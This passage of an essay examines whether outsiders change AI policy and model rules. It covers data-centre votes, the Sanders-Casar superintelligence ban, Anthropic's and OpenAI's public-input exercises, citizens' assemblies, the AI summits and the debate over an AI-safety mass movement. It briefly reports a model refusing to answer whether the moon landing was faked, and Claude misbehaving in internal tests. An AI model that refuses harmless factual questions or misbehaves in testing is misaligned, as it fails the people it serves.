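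It is unclear how much AI and data centers affected the congressional election results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, are more cautious. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same of other issues, such as the cost of living.

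Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If he is right, insulation may have made the industry's political spending less effective, because donors who don't understand voters are likely to waste money. But a well-informed company could have expected the anger and decided it needed the data centers anyway.

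Local votes also have limits, because a town that refuses a data center can't regulate the model that would have run there, and the company can look for land in the next county. Residents could veto something AI developers need. People harmed by hiring software or deepfakes have no similar veto, so the data center votes are a poor guide to how much power those people have.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

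Some politicians now want far stricter limits on AI than any the labs have proposed. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in Reason, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI", objected that the list of traits is broad enough to cover existing systems.

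The bill has not become law. In November Casar told Reason that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in December, according to Newsweek. Democrats will control Congress, but Trump can veto whatever they pass, and Democrats who represent districts with many technology jobs may not support a ban.

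The bill counts against the view that wealthy insiders control which policies are considered. Its sponsors are among the industry's harshest critics, and a ban would destroy much of the value of Andreessen's and Amodei's companies and investments. But the AI safety community spent years and a great deal of donors' money describing the danger the bill addresses. Research grants and fellowships probably helped make superintelligence a subject that a senator could legislate on, though the donors lost control over what politicians proposed to do about it.

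The evidence that AI wealth influences policy is strongest for which options the government considers and for details such as the RAISE Act's fines, and weakest for who wins elections. Casar's narrower bill will help test how far that influence reaches. Amodei's waiting period addresses the same danger as a ban on recursive self-improvement but would let the labs continue after two or three months. If Congress starts with the ban and ends with the waiting period, researchers should find out who suggested the change and whether anyone outside the labs had a chance to object.

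## What changes when outsiders are given a say?

Some outsiders have commented on how AI models should behave, and a few have helped write the rules. These exercises are rough tests of the claim that a narrow social circle skews what AI developers care about. If it does, people outside that circle should ask for different things. Agreement between outsiders and developers would count against the claim, but only if the outsiders were free to raise whatever they liked. It therefore matters who chose the questions, and whether anyone had to act on the answers.

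### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a set of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and Claude learns to give answers like the ones picked. Anthropic's staff wrote the first constitution, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the separate choices of many crowdworkers.

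In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the public to write a constitution for an experimental model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because people in pilot tests had often been confused. The trial therefore left out those who knew least about AI, including some who may be affected by it without knowing.

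The organizers set the topic by inviting people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", but participants could write their own rules. They voted on short statements and added new ones on a website called Polis, where the organizers had supplied 21 statements to start with, seven based directly on Anthropic's constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that a model's principles could not meet, such as that AI should report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. It presumably would also have removed a demand that Anthropic slow down or compensate workers.

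Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by its support in both groups:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed support from about 85 percent of each. In the raw data, one group had 708 people and the other had 386. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one would have had 86 percent support overall but failed with a score of 0.60.

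*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large minority from rules it dislikes, but a minority can't add a rule that most other people don't want. That is a serious limit for affected communities, who often complain that other people don't share their concerns.

### How the public's rules differed

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its rules also more often described good behavior to aim for, while Anthropic's focused on bad behavior to avoid.

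The trial had no comparison group, so a difference of that size is consistent with insulation but doesn't establish it. Small teams at two labs, or two random samples of Americans, might also share only half their ideas. The trial also covered only how a chatbot should answer, so it could not show whether the public would spend less than insiders do on preventing rogue AI and more on, for example, preventing fraud.

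The researchers then trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. Both did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and math, and human raters found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's rules was less biased in all nine categories. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

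Reports disagree on whether raters noticed a difference in harmlessness. Huang and colleagues report a barely statistically significant gap of 22 Elo points, apparently in favor of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports no significant difference. Even a 22-point gap is small, since it means winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

The public's rules did not make the model more politically balanced. On questions from opinion polls, both models' answers were slightly closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. Other parts of training evidently also shape a model's answers, so changing the rules has a limited effect.

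The trial may have understated the effect of the public's principles. The researchers trained both models on the same prompts, few of which were relevant to some of those principles, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake". Anthropic also doubts that the team could have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to repeat the experiment without a lab's cooperation.

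### What reached Claude

Anthropic did not have to use the public's rules, and it adopted very few of them. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company added one principle from the trial to the constitution for the models it released in March 2024. Under that principle, Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the constitution's other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023.

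This is still a clear case of wider input correcting an oversight. Anthropic's own list discouraged discrimination but didn't focus specifically on accessibility, and disability was one of the two categories where the public's rules reduced bias most. However, it doesn't show that the staff overlooked accessibility because of whom they knew.

In 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them. It asked for comments from "various external experts" and from earlier versions of Claude, but did not repeat the public vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, objects that "a team in San Francisco" determined Claude's values although people in dozens of countries use it. It also argues that such a thorough document can make questions seem settled that the public should still be debating. Anthropic can reply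 that it published the whole text and invited criticism. Outsiders can therefore dispute particular passages, but they can't require the company to change them.

Anthropic has also started inviting outsiders to talk. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company chose the guests and the first subject, how good character forms.

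After scholars described in one conversation how a mentor can act as an external conscience, researchers tested the idea by giving Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests, though the researchers don't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing. The scholars had given Anthropic a new way to make its models behave well, which was already one of its goals, but hadn't changed its priorities. The company plans later discussions about work and the distribution of power, where guests may be more likely to question its goals.

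### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reports a further exercise with about 1,000 people. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English.

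OpenAI had more control over the questions than the organizers of the 2023 trial did. It chose the prompts, generated four possible answers to each, and asked participants to rank the answers and explain their choices. Participants did not suggest subjects or comment on the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time.

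That figure probably overstates how far the public agrees with OpenAI's rules. The model that applied them had learned from data on human preferences, so it may have interpreted vague rules in ways people tend to like. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random rankings would also have agreed half the time. Participants could also choose only among answers written by models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than leading models' answers. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by generating answers that reflected different opinions.

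The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models could write political content for a broad audience. The company refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people and put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults, though participants had supported both.

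In those two cases, outsiders wanted fewer restrictions than the company did. This doesn't fit the idea that wider input would make AI companies more careful about present harms. OpenAI refused tailored political content because someone could use it to manipulate people on a large scale. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they had little reason to consider that danger. Insiders may well have known better here. But if a company can always cite risks that participants didn't consider, it can reject any request it dislikes.

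The survey did not bind OpenAI, whose internal reviewers made the final decisions and were less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. The researchers also did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges this and has made the data available to other researchers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a second dataset, released by OpenAI in January 2026 and designed to show why people prefer one answer to another.

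### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives the public more control over the subject. Organizers choose members by lot to reflect the population, and the members hear from experts, discuss an issue and recommend policies. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met over four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, and 734 completed a survey. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend, and the organizers drew 40 of them, adjusting the odds to balance age, sex, education and political views.

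The 40 citizens chose five issues themselves: the role of the state, access and education, work, ways to tell human creations from AI-generated ones, and responsible use. They proposed a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for more funding for sports clubs, scouts and theater so that people would keep meeting in person, an idea that rarely comes up in debates about AI safety.

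None of the five issues was mainly about losing control of AI, although 63 percent of people in the earlier survey were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Fewer were as concerned about job losses (59 percent) or biased decisions (50 percent). When respondents picked up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 21 percent of all choices were for preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and 9 percent were for preventing unemployment and supporting workers.

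The citizens did touch on the subject. They called AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanted to limit its power to make decisions without people. But they may have concentrated on problems that the Swiss government could do something about, for example by retraining clerks, because it has little power over a lab in San Francisco. Someone who fears a catastrophe can still spend four days discussing jobs and schools, so an assembly's agenda is an imperfect guide to its members' worries.

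The host, the EPFL AI Center, may also have influenced the result. It is part of a university that does AI research, and one of the university's professors gave the introductory talk. The citizens recommended long-term research funding and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They also left with a more favorable view of AI than they arrived with. In their exit survey, however, they gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality.

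No government had promised to follow the Swiss proposals. Supporters elsewhere want assemblies with more official standing. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* urges the British government to set up a permanent one, though the recommendation came from a meeting of "stakeholders" at the University of Edinburgh in March 2026. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has recommended an assembly on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Irish assemblies have sometimes been influential. One recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum.

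### AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

International AI summits offer another comparison, because both the guests and the subjects have changed since the first one.

| Summit | Who took part | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 150 invited guests; 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | National leaders and ministers; 16 AI companies made safety commitments | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
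| Paris, February 2025 | People from more than 100 countries | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments and companies, with a large public exhibition | Skills, inclusion, economic development, access to computing power, safe AI |

Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. They called the event a "missed opportunity" and complained that it had marginalized the workers and communities AI affects most. A few critical groups, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, did attend. The French organizers of the Paris summit consulted far more widely, and their partners gathered opinions from over 10,000 members of the public. Afterward, Dario Amodei called that summit a missed opportunity too,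 because he thought it had paid too little attention to the speed and dangers of AI progress. More than 100 civil society groups had used the summit to call for limits on AI's environmental damage.

The summits' agenda broadened as more people took part, as we would expect if insulation had narrowed it. But host governments chose both the guests and the subjects, so the wider participation may not have caused the wider agenda. France wanted to attract investment in AI, and India, which hosted the first of these summits in the Global South, wanted AI to help its economy grow. African governments also tend to describe AI as an opportunity. National interests could therefore explain the new subjects even if nobody at the summits listened to affected workers.

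Expert meetings have also broadened their agendas, with no comparable change in who attends. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a conference on AI safety research, separate from the summits. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to its report, including staff from frontier labs, government institutes, universities and nonprofits. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list child safety, sexual deepfakes and mental health among the research priorities, alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They say that misuse has grown precipitously, so evidence of actual harm may have changed the experts' agenda without many new participants. But the report's summary on AI agents in the economy covers making them reliable enough for businesses to adopt, and does not mention people who might lose their jobs to them.

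### The dispute over a popular movement

The AI safety community is having its own argument about whether to involve outsiders. For years, most of its members tried to influence labs and governments from the inside. This had some success, such as safety testing by the UK AI Security Institute, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that the gains have been fragile. For example, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Some campaigners now want to recruit people whose main worry about AI isn't extinction.

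Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that many more people will protest over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers than over extinction. He told Transformer that organizers focus on the people a problem affects most because those people fight hardest. He thinks the public's immediate worries and existential risk both arise because a few investors and executives have too much power and answer to nobody. He also thinks Congress will act on AI with or without the safety community, so a group with no allies will have no say in the result.

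John Sherman, a former television producer from Baltimore who runs the AI Risk Network, makes a similar case. His main fear is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that subject. Transformer gives the example of an Ohio family. The father is uneasy about his employer's new AI policies, a data center is going up behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman says campaigners should "run full speed ahead" toward people who worry about their children or about data centers. He also wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, because he thinks safety researchers sound like foreigners there.

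Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the safety community's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's broad, mild support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. He also fears that existential risk would drop out of any bill written to satisfy everyone in a large coalition. He doubts that demands that can rally people, such as a moratorium on data centers, make good policy. He admits there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else and says he has no solution to it.

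Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, agrees with Leicht. Nguyen expects that people who understand AI poorly would overwhelm an alliance, and cites data centers' water use as an issue on which the two sides already disagree. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, replies that many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. But she notes that climate campaigners, despite their disagreements, share the goal of slowing global warming. Striking screenwriters, a data center's neighbors and researchers who fear superintelligence have no such shared goal.

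### What recent campaigns show

Protests about extinction have stayed small. In March 2026, a march in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. They were mostly men and nearly all white, and some carried signs that few passersby would have understood. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said that people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. By contrast, the local votes against data centers in November support McCoy and Sherman's view of what motivates people. But those votes were about construction near the voters' homes, and they don't show that the same people would join a campaign about superintelligence.

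A campaign can attract a wide range of supporters without taking up side issues. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Signing a statement takes much less effort than marching or voting, so the signatures are weak evidence that a lasting movement would follow.

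Leicht fears that existential risk will be dropped to please a broader audience, and that a popular movement will produce poorly designed proposals. Bernie Sanders, a populist who mostly campaigns about billionaires and workers, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, at the institute's offices in Berkeley in February 2026. His bill that September was aimed first at superintelligence, which is evidence against the first fear. But if critics are right that the bill would also cover existing AI systems, it is the kind of poorly designed proposal Leicht expects.

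Leicht's worry about credibility also has some support. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack, and most activists reject violence. Transformer suggests that a larger, better organized movement might give angry people something more useful to do. One attack can't show whether this is true, since a larger movement would also reach more people who might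 turn violent.

Nonviolent but disruptive protest can sometimes help a cause. Social Change Lab studied Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked these tactics and the group itself said they had failed, but the researchers credit the group with drawing attention to the subject and helping more moderate groups win changes in policy. British campaigners against the slave trade combined lobbying with popular support, but they took 20 years to get from their first committee in 1787 to the law of 1807, which is longer than people who expect superintelligence within a few years think they have.

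As a compromise, PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they support its call for a pause. This prevents new members from dropping existential risk from the agenda, which Leicht fears they would do. But it also means that a parent worried about chatbots can join without much say in what the campaign asks for.
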